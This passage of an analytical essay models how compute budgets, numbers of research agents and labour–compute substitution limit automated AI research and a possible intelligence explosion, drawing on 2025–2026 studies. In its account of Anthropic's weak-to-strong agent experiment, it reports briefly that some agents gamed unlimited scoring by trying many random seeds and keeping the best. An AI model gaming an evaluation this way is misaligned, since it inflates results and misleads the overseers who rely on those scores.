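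If the average idea were neutral, splitting the budget equally would do no harm in theory, because tiny runs would then be the most efficient. But if each run needed 10 units for set-up, as in the earlier variation on the example, 100 researchers with 10 units each would have nothing left for experiments.

Dividing a budget equally among teams can also be wasteful, because some teams have better ideas or less noisy measurements. Sudijono and colleagues calculated how Netflix should divide 250 million test users among three programmes. The best split was 112, 89 and 49 million, where one more user would add the same value in each programme. They also calculated how to divide 50 new ideas among programmes with separate, fixed pools of users, and the best split was 30, 20 and none.

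*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes a compromise for AI agents. Four agents start separately with about 6% of the budget each, and only the best one's work continues. The method branches this way twice more later in the search.

### How many agents it takes to run the experiments

One agent can manage many runs. If each agent manages k runs per period, B/(k × s*) agents are enough to use the whole budget.

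In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described autoresearch, a system in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model's predictions improve. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

SkyPilot, a project that makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, then gave a single agent 16 GPUs. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 produced valid results. It completed nine times as many experiments an hour as it could have with one GPU, but it used 16 times as many GPUs, so it saved time but not compute.

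Most of the improvement came early. The first 200 or so experiments lowered the model's prediction error from 1.003 to 0.981 bits per byte, the next 500 lowered it to 0.974, and the last 210 made almost no difference. More agents with similar ideas would probably have reached this level sooner but not lowered the error much further.

Agents spend even less of their time working when experiments take longer. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day research campaign on post-training, the stages that follow a language model's main training. The agents spent about 9% of their time working and most of the rest waiting for jobs to finish. Less than 1% of the available GPU-hours were lost while GPUs waited for an agent. Each hour of agent work supported about 80 GPU-hours of jobs.

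At that ratio, OpenAI's research and development compute for 2024, about 2.5 billion GPU-hours at $2 each, would keep about 3,500 agents busy around the clock. This is only an illustration, because large training runs need less attention per GPU-hour and tiny ones need more. But it suggests that even a company with a very large budget may need only thousands of agents to run its experiments, rather than millions.

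A group can have plenty of agents and GPUs but still leave the GPUs idle much of the time. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) used more than a thousand agent sessions to write faster GPU kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic. Early on, agents had reserved every GPU, but the GPUs were only about 13% busy because each reservation also covered slow preparation on CPUs. Moving that preparation out of the reservation, along with several other changes, raised the number of candidate kernels tested per hour 3.6-fold on the same GPUs. More agents would probably only have lengthened the queue, though the developers have not varied the number of agents to test this.

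### Choosing from more proposals

Researchers who can't run another experiment can still propose ideas, and the group can then test only the most promising. Suppose judgement alone predicts an idea's gain with a validity of 0.3. If the group tests a share p of its proposals, the chosen ideas' judgement scores average φ(z)/p standard deviations above the mean, where φ is the standard normal density and z is the cut-off. For the top tenth, this is 1.755. The average gain of the tested ideas is therefore 0.3 × 1.755 = 0.53 standard deviations above the average for all proposals.

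The table shows the effect of testing the top 100 proposals with 10 units each, again using the retailer's numbers.

| Proposals | Share tested | Rise in average quality, in multiples of ω | Average gain of tested ideas | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0 | −5.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.53 | −2.4 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.80 | −1.0 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.01 | about 0 | 89 |

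Even weak judgement is very valuable because it removes many bad ideas that would otherwise use compute. But each tenfold increase in proposals raises average quality by less than the one before. If the validity of judgement doubled from 0.3 to 0.6, 1,000 proposals would raise the average by 1.05, slightly more than 100,000 proposals would at 0.3. If validity were zero, extra proposals would not raise the average.

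The calculation assumes that the judge is as accurate on the proposals it rates highest as on ordinary ones. With 100,000 proposals, the top 100 may include many that the judge overrates because of a particular weakness.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) offers some evidence that agents need fewer experiments when they discuss proposals before testing them. Its agents propose changes, criticise one another's proposals and share results on a forum. On the autoresearch task, a team of nine needed 34 experiments to reach about 0.978 bits per byte, while a single agent needed 65. When both continued from the team's best recipe, the team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments and the single agent found none in 100.

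The team's advantage in the first comparison was mainly speed, since a longer run by the single agent reached 0.9773. The team also used more tokens. When Gao and colleagues removed the three agents whose job was to analyse results and propose experiments, the total improvement shrank by about a fifth, but they ran each version only once.

### Getting more from each run

Reducing the noise in experiments also raises the number of researchers that a budget can support. The efficient size, s*, is proportional to the square of the noise, so halving the noise in the retailer example cuts s* from 37.5 to 9.4. The same 1,000 units then support about 107 runs instead of 27, and their total value rises from 3.5 to 14. Researchers can reduce noise by using finer measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer.

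Consistent scoring helps too. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built agents for machine learning competitions, where earlier systems' results often got worse the longer they searched. The new system scores every candidate on the same hidden data and keeps separate data for the final choice. Its average result rose from the 81.5th percentile of competitors after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72. They concluded that earlier systems had declined because noisy evaluation let lucky candidates win, not because the agents had memorised the data.

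Stopping bad runs early frees compute for other ideas. *ComputeWise* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a simulated GPU cluster and nine candidate optimisers. Half an hour of training was enough to show that eight of them couldn't meet the standard for adoption. If each full run took eight hours, stopping those eight after half an hour would reduce the total from 72 hours to 12. Agents don't reliably save compute this way yet, and telling them to finish faster or keep every GPU busy didn't solve the problem. Early stopping can also discard an optimiser that would have done better later, because loss curves for different optimisers can cross late in training.

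AI researchers disagree about how much all this could help. In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine every employee replaced by 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would give 900 times as much intellectual labour, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. The middle columns show their estimates of how much each improvement would speed up experiments, except that the prioritisation figures for researchers 1, 3 and 5 refer to whole projects. The last column shows the overall pace of AI progress implied by their answers.

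| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller runs where possible | Better prioritisation | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.05x | 1.2x | 1.5x to 3x |
| 2 | 1.5x to 2x | Less than fixing bugs | More than fixing bugs | About the same as fixing bugs | 3.3x |
| 3 | 2x to 5x | 2x to 4x | 10x | 10x to 100x | 20x |
| 4 | 2x to 5x | 2x to 5x | "Massively" faster | Little effect | 2.5x to 10x |
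| 5 | 1.05x | 1.1x to 1.15x | 1.15x to 1.2x | 1.05x | 3x to 10x |

All five interviewees expected much less than a 900-fold speed-up, which fits the idea of a saturation number. But their estimates of the speed-up from smaller runs range from 5% to tenfold. The argument for a low estimate is that some methods work only in large models. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3. The interviewees also disagreed about whether good researchers already choose experiments about as well as anyone could. One thought the value of experiments follows a power law, so better selection could concentrate compute on the few that matter most.

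These are guesses from five people in the interviewers' professional networks, made before today's research agents existed. The scenario also included free compute for running the copies.

### When the ideas are too similar

A thousand agents running the same model may think of much the same things. Suppose that the qualities of any two ideas have a correlation of c. Each idea's quality is then the sum of a part that all the ideas share and a part of its own, and only the second part differs between ideas. That part has a standard deviation of ω√(1−c), so choosing the best of n ideas gives an expected gain of

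ω × √(1−c) × e(n),

where e(n) is, as before, the expected maximum of n independent draws. If c is 0.5, the gain shrinks by 29%, and 100 ideas are worth only as much as 16 independent ones. Even 1,000 such ideas do slightly worse than 100 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.75, 100 ideas are worth about six.

The formula assumes that the group can measure quality exactly. Noise increases the loss, because similar ideas differ only slightly in quality while the noise stays the same size. In very noisy tests, the multiplier approaches 1−c.

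Agents converge on the same ideas in practice. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel at Anthropic. The agents worked in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) but shared findings on a forum and could download one another's code. They had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Their score, performance gap recovered, is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

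When each agent started with its own loosely defined research direction, the team improved faster and finished with a higher score than a team without assigned directions. Claude sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families of methods to measure their diversity. Without assigned directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

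The team also tried generating a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse. The ideas again clustered in a few directions, and many that sounded sensible failed when tested. This is a reason for caution about the screening calculation above, because agents that generate many proposals may not produce independent ideas or judge them reliably.

Agents can have such similar ideas that they duplicate one another's experiments. When Gao and colleagues had six agents work without seeing one another's results, five found the same first improvement within their first two experiments. The agents spent about a third of their budget on duplicates.

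Sharing results prevents some of this, and giving agents specialised roles seems to help further. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with shared experience and specialised roles wrote GPU kernels with 1.9% to 27.5% lower latency than those from independent agents. In all seven comparisons, they also beat agents that shared experience but had no specialised roles.

### The agents' own compute

Agents need compute to think as well as to run experiments. If each run needs a units of inference (the compute an agent uses to write code and interpret results), and each of M proposals needs q units to write and judge, the budget becomes

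B = n × (s + a) + M × q.

Suppose each proposal uses 0.01 units. In the screening example, 10,000 proposals would use 100 of the 1,000 units. Each of the 100 tests would shrink from 10 units to 9, and the expected total gain would fall from 45 to about 42, still far above the 15 from 1,000 proposals. But 100,000 proposals would use the entire budget, leaving nothing for tests. So even in a shared pool, total value eventually falls as the number of agents grows.

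Inference is currently a small part of the total cost. In the example from *ComputeWise*, the agent's tokens cost about $2, while the GPU time it held was worth about $520. SkyPilot puts the agent's cost at about $9 out of a total of less than $300. In *Athanor*, inference accounted for 9% of a total of about $11,800. But these campaigns used few agents per GPU. A group that added thousands of agents to write and debate proposals would spend a much larger share of its budget on inference.

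### What happens when the number of agents changes

Gao and colleagues come closest to testing the saturation number directly. They tried teams of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents on three tasks. Lower scores are better for language model training, and higher scores are better for the other two.

| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model training (bits per byte) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |
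| Predicting a drug side effect (AUROC, a measure of accuracy) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a viral protein (rank correlation) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |

For language model training, teams of two, four and nine agents did equally well, and a team of 14 did clearly worse. Every training run lasted five minutes, so shorter runs can't explain the decline. Larger teams may do worse because they have fewer chances to learn from results. The 14 agents completed 50 experiments in about four rounds, while two agents took about 26 rounds to complete 51.

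Most of these are single runs, and the number of language model experiments varied from 38 to 71. On the side-effect task, three repeats with 9 agents averaged 0.853, so the difference between 9 and 14 agents could easily be chance. The decline on the protein task is much larger than the variation between repeats. Gao and colleagues recommend using just enough agents to occupy the available compute, then adding analysts only while they improve results or bring new kinds of proposals.

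Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, studied larger numbers of agents on 12 tasks, from writing GPU kernels to constructing formal proofs. Every agent had 12 hours, so adding agents also added compute. Even so, 50 independent agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 achieved.

On all four tasks tested, a single team of 100 agents scored lower than a single team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. A team's average result is better than a lone agent's, but one large team produces only one result, while several small teams produce several, from which the best can be chosen.

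No public study has varied how many agents share a fixed pool of training compute while keeping the number of runs and the agents' own token use constant. No public study has let agents sharing such a pool choose the size of each run, either. The flat line in the theory is therefore a prediction with some indirect support.

### Whether the gains moved to bigger models

According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the improvements Karpathy's agent found in a 12-layer model also worked in a 24-layer one. Together, they cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. Both models were small, however. The test also covered all 20 changes together, so some could have been useless or slightly harmful at the larger size.

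SkyPilot reported no test on a larger model, but its agent noticed that some rankings changed between two kinds of GPU. The faster kind completed about 9% more training steps in five minutes. One setting for the final learning rate sometimes won on the slower GPUs but consistently lost on the faster ones. The agent then tested ideas on the slower GPUs and repeated the best two or three on the faster ones. Kahn quotes Karpathy describing a similar plan for frontier companies, where swarms of agents would tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger ones.

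The evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. The nine agents reached a score of 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The experiments used models with half a billion and four billion parameters. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the best result, so part of such a score can be luck.

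Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78 in the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't extract a good enough signal from the larger model, and they had tried only one simple way of doing so. The winning method, which scored 0.97, also worked on new mathematics and programming data, but they reported no test of it at production scale.

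## Does the shortage get worse as the largest models grow?

The saturation number, B/s*, is based on a fixed budget B and a fixed efficient run size s*. This is reasonable over a month, but over several years both research compute and the largest training runs become many times larger. The number of useful experiments then depends on whether s* grows with them.

### A fixed amount of compute or a fixed share of the largest run

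Let F be the compute of the frontier run. If a useful experiment takes a fixed amount of compute, say 10²⁰ FLOP, a bigger budget always pays for more experiments. If it takes a fixed share of the frontier run, 1/x, then s* = F/x and the budget pays for

n = B/s* = x × B/F

near-frontier experiments. These get scarcer whenever F grows faster than B.

Suppose that each year research compute triples and the frontier run grows fivefold, and that a company starts with enough compute for 100 useful experiments. Each year the company can run three times as many fixed-size experiments but 40% fewer near-frontier ones, because each near-frontier experiment needs five times as much compute as the year before. The middle column shows the case where the useful size grows as the square root of F.

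| Year | Useful size is fixed | Useful size grows as √F | Useful size is a fixed share of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 134 | 60 |
| 2 | 900 | 180 | 36 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 241 | 22 |

More generally, if s* grows as F^a, the number of useful experiments rises every year as long as a is below about 0.68 (log 3 / log 5), even if the experiments get larger.

To test a method for solving mathematics problems, a researcher needs a model that can solve a few of them, and that requirement doesn't rise when another team trains a bigger model. But transfer error probably depends on how much more compute the target run uses than the proxy run. If the frontier run grows fivefold, a proxy run that had a thousandth of its compute now has only a five-thousandth, and the researcher has to extrapolate further.

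Barnett's list of innovations gives an estimate of *a*. The compute used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Together, these growth rates imply that *a* is about 0.6, a little below the break-even point. This estimate is rough because researchers may have used bigger runs than they needed.

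Cunningham and colleagues also cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the total computing power of AI chips. If research compute grew at that rate, companies could run 18% to 34% fewer near-frontier experiments each year. But some of the growth in F comes from longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects this growth to stop around 2027 because runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Without longer runs, F's annual growth would drop from between four- and fivefold to between 2.9- and 3.6-fold, about the same as the growth in chips. Near-frontier experiments would then stop getting scarcer unless companies devoted a growing share of their chips to each frontier run, which they could do only until that share reached 100%.

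### What the budgets of four companies imply

How much a shortage of experiments matters depends on whether more research labour can make up for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2 and compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs uses about 2% more compute per worker. Enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of compute when σ is above 1, but when it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits total research effort, however many researchers there are.

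Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the budgets of DeepMind (2014 to 2024), OpenAI (2016 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and DeepSeek (2023 to 2024). They count 27 firm-years, although the periods they list add up to 25.

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether a software-only intelligence explosion is possible, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, become better researchers as a result, and so accelerate progress without any new hardware. In their model, a σ below 1 rules this out unless each advance makes the next one easier to find. But if advances did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which they consider implausible.

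They fitted two equations. Let H be the number of employees and w the wage divided by the price of compute. If the inputs to research are labour and compute, then

ln(B/H) = constant + σ ln w.

If the inputs are labour and near-frontier experiments, x × B/F, then

ln(B/H) = constant + σ ln w + (1 − σ) ln F.

The first equation gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute close substitutes. The second gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

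The results differ because compute became cheaper while frontier runs became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, the frontier run grows tenfold, and a company uses six times as much compute per employee. In the first equation, compute per employee rises sixfold as its price halves, so σ is ln 6/ln 2, or 2.58. In the second, the price of a near-frontier experiment rises fivefold relative to wages (ten times the compute at half the price) and the number per employee falls to 0.6 of what it was, so σ is about 0.32. In both cases the company spends three times as much on compute for each dollar of wages. Under the first equation it looks like the company is taking advantage of cheap compute, while under the second it looks like it is paying more for something it can't do without.

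A constant x has no effect on σ. If runs with a thousandth of the frontier run's compute are informative enough, the company has 1,000 times as many experiments in every year, so the percentage changes stay the same. But if the useful size is a fixed amount of compute, x grows in proportion to F. F then cancels out of x × B/F, and the second equation becomes the first. The two estimates of σ correspond to the two extremes in the table above, and we can't get a single estimate from the data until we know how the useful size grows.

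Whitfill and Wu note that if the first equation were right, adding training compute to it shouldn't change σ. Adding it changed σ a great deal, which seems to favour the second equation. However, this test is weak because they estimated research compute from a single press report. The report put the ratio of OpenAI's research compute to its training compute at 1:3 in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

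It also puts F on both sides of the second equation. The left side becomes ln F − ln 3 − ln H, so once the regression accounts for F, only headcount is left to explain. The −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount hardly varied with the relative price of labour. If the first equation were right, adding F would also tend to push σ towards zero, because F reflects whatever made a company use more or less compute than prices alone predict.

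Josh You estimates that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 R&D compute on final runs, a figure Cunningham and colleagues cite. This implies a ratio of research to training compute of up to about 9:1, nearly 30 times the assumed ratio, though the two ratios are probably based on different definitions of research and training. Even an error that large would change only the constant, not the estimates of σ, if it were the same every year. A trend in the ratio would matter much more. If research compute rose by 1% relative to training compute whenever labour became 1% more expensive relative to compute, both estimates of σ would be 1 too low.

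Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with other samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ, labour and compute | σ, labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

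They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the value of 0.89, being below 1, would make labour and compute weak complements. The values in the right-hand column are consistently low, but every row relies on the same assumption about research compute or a closely related one. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources.

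### Has a shortage already slowed progress?

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that history is evidence against the view that progress depends on near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs. The largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If the view were right, progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

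The growth rates support his premise. Epoch AI estimates that the installed computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months, or grows about 2.3-fold a year. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run roughly halves every year.

Critics reply that each leading company could have kept its own supply of experiments constant. Suppose a company used to spend $1 million on a final run and now spends $100 million. If its budget for experiments is half the cost of the final run in both cases, it can afford 500 experiments at a thousandth of the final run's size each time. The worldwide total would fall because fewer companies can spend that much. That might still do some damage, since companies now share less of what they learn.

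Defenders of Davidson's argument suspect that the number of near-frontier experiments companies could run fell too, because OpenAI's largest runs in 2015 probably used far less than a tenth of its compute, but they have no firm figures. If final runs used 1% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2015, the increase to 10% in 2024 would mean it could run about a tenth as many near-frontier experiments. Data from 2024 alone can't establish a trend.

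It is also unclear how steady progress has been. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, but these cover different parts of the training process and different model sizes. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, think the evidence for a constant rate is weak.

Even perfectly steady progress would be consistent with a moderate bottleneck. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, and the extra researchers could have made up for scarcer experiments if σ was, say, 0.7, but not if it was zero. So the history is stronger evidence against Whitfill and Wu's most extreme result than against a bottleneck in general.

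Larger runs may also have hidden a shortage by making new kinds of improvement available. For example, the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that measured software progress may include gains that only rising compute made possible. Researchers with fixed hardware wouldn't get those gains.

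The same decade is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the compute bottleneck, in which raw compute and labour are strong complements. By one rough estimate, the compute available for experiments grew by seven or eight orders of magnitude after 2012, while frontier research labour grew by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour would have become the limit long ago and companies would have had little reason to keep buying chips, yet they bought far more. The case for a severe compute bottleneck is therefore stronger if we count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because their number has changed much less.

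### The slow corporations

If compute and labour each account for half of research effort at the start, then for σ below 1, unlimited labour could speed up progress by at most a factor of

2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The ceiling is about five if σ is 0.7, which is close to one estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and about 30 if σ is 0.83. Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible for AI research, because researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop bad ones early. He puts σ between 0.83 and 1, where a shortage of compute would hardly matter until research labour had grown enormously.

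A 2025 thought experiment supports a high ceiling by considering much less research labour instead of much more. It compares three companies, each with about 10 million H100-years of compute (one H100 chip running for a year).

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a frontier company | Similar to frontier companies today | Similar to the world's 100 best |
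| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents a company with very fast AI researchers, for whom a year feels like 50 years and the chips seem very slow. Most people expect the slow company to achieve far less than the normal one, even though both have the same total compute. The argument is that, if so, we should also expect the automated company to achieve far more than the normal one, because it would be a strange coincidence if extra labour stopped helping at exactly the level companies have today.

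Someone who believes in a compute bottleneck can answer that the slow company has plenty of compute but too little time to write experiments that use it. Real researchers constantly ask for more compute, so more labour might help them less than it would help the slow company. But this answer implies that the slow company would gain almost nothing from more chips, which seems wrong, since it could run every experiment at a larger size or let a computer search through thousands of architectures.

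Others object that a week is too short for a frontier training run, and that 500 million chips can't speed up a single run in proportion to their number. Readers of the thought experiment are meant to ignore these limits, for instance by imagining faster chips, but some find that hard. A stronger objection is that the slow company inherits methods designed for a different balance of people and chips. If it had always had so little labour, it would have automated hyperparameter searches and shortened its training runs years ago. It would probably still be slower than the normal company, but nobody knows by how much, and estimates of the automated company's advantage are at least as uncertain.

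The comparison is a reason to doubt that the ceiling is very low. It doesn't show whether useful experiments get scarcer over time, because all three companies have the same compute and could aim for a frontier run of the same size.

### The target doesn't have to be the largest possible run

Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. Whitfill and Wu answer that the frontier run benefits equally, so B/F stays the same. Who is right depends on what the company is trying to build.

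If a lab always trains the largest model it can, F stays large however good the algorithms become. If it instead wants a model with particular abilities, such as those of a good AI researcher, F is the compute needed to reach them. With algorithms improving threefold a year, that amount falls by two-thirds each year, and the same budget allows three times as many experiments of the same size relative to F as it did the year before.

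A company could also choose a smaller target. If it aimed for a final run 1,000 times smaller than it could afford, it could run 1,000 times as many experiments near the target size. To match the larger run, its algorithms would have to become 1,000 times more compute-efficient, which would take a little over six years at threefold a year. If the extra experiments and automated researchers made progress ten times as fast, the same gain would take seven or eight months.

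This would fail if smaller models lacked an ability the research depended on. Nobody could have developed today's reasoning models through experiments on GPT-2, however many they ran. But a final run a thousandth the size of a 10²⁸ FLOP run would still use 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than training GPT-2 did. Some of the improvements might also fade at a larger scale, but that would matter only when the company went back to larger runs.

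For the same reason, the growth of frontier runs has limited bearing on a software-only explosion. Such an explosion by definition involves no new hardware, so F can't grow faster than B for long. Near-frontier experiments might be scarce from the start, but a company wouldn't have to let them get scarcer.

### How the 2026 models treat experiments

Cunningham and colleagues model how AI capabilities feed back into AI research, and include experimental compute as one of several possible bottlenecks. They call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the gain so far at about 9% per point, based on a survey of Anthropic staff that they think exaggerates the benefit.

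That calculation assumes that experimental compute has roughly tripled each year along with the supply of chips, which amounts to counting fixed-size experiments. Counting near-frontier experiments instead would actually lower the threshold. The model measures the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, so if effort grew more slowly, each unit of it must have achieved more. Suppose, for illustration, that each year labour tripled and the number of near-frontier experiments fell by a quarter, with labour and experiments each counting for half of research effort. Effort would then have grown only 1.5-fold a year, and the threshold would drop from 15% to about 6%. The estimated benefit would also fall, from 9% to about 4%, because AI would be adding to only half of research effort, and it would keep falling as experiments became the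 limit.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. But they are unsure whether experiments will need that much, since researchers already extrapolate from very small runs and could get better at it. They also calculate that fully automated research could make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, but this calculation ignores limits on compute and data.

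That calculation uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research effort in three areas of AI. The returns are above 1 if doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency, which an explosion requires. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, but they also estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort. If σ is exactly 1 and only labour grows, the returns are a third as large, between 0.4 and 0.63, and progress slows down. So compute could prevent an explosion even if σ is well above zero.

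Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds an explosion in 49% of simulations. The model includes only the compute that runs the automated researchers and explicitly leaves out the compute for experiments. The 49% is therefore an estimate of the chance that AI labour could replace human labour quickly enough for an explosion, assuming experiments don't limit progress.

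### What would settle the question

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how many improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute, and note that AI agents would be cheaper subjects than people. If doubling either the agents or the compute alone achieved little, but doubling both achieved a lot, the two would be strong complements. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

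These trials would estimate σ at one moment. To find out how the useful size grows, a company would have to search its records for the smallest run that correctly predicted the benefit of each change it adopted, and compare that run with the frontier run of the time. It would also need to include changes it rejected, for the same reasons that lists of famous innovations are misleading. If the useful run grew about as fast as F, near-frontier experiments would be the right thing to count. Publishing the compute spent on experiments each year would at least replace the assumption of a constant 1:3 ratio.

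Outsiders could start to answer this with existing results. DataDecide's models come in 14 sizes, so a researcher could treat several of the larger sizes as targets in turn and, for each, find the smallest model that ranks 80% of the pairs of data recipes correctly. If that model stays the same size as the target grows, the useful size is fixed, at least for choosing data. If it stays at about 2% of the target's compute, as it was for the billion-parameter models, the useful size grows in proportion to the target's compute. The test would stop at a billion parameters, and Ho and Whitfill point out that testing the pattern at frontier scale would take enough compute for a frontier run.
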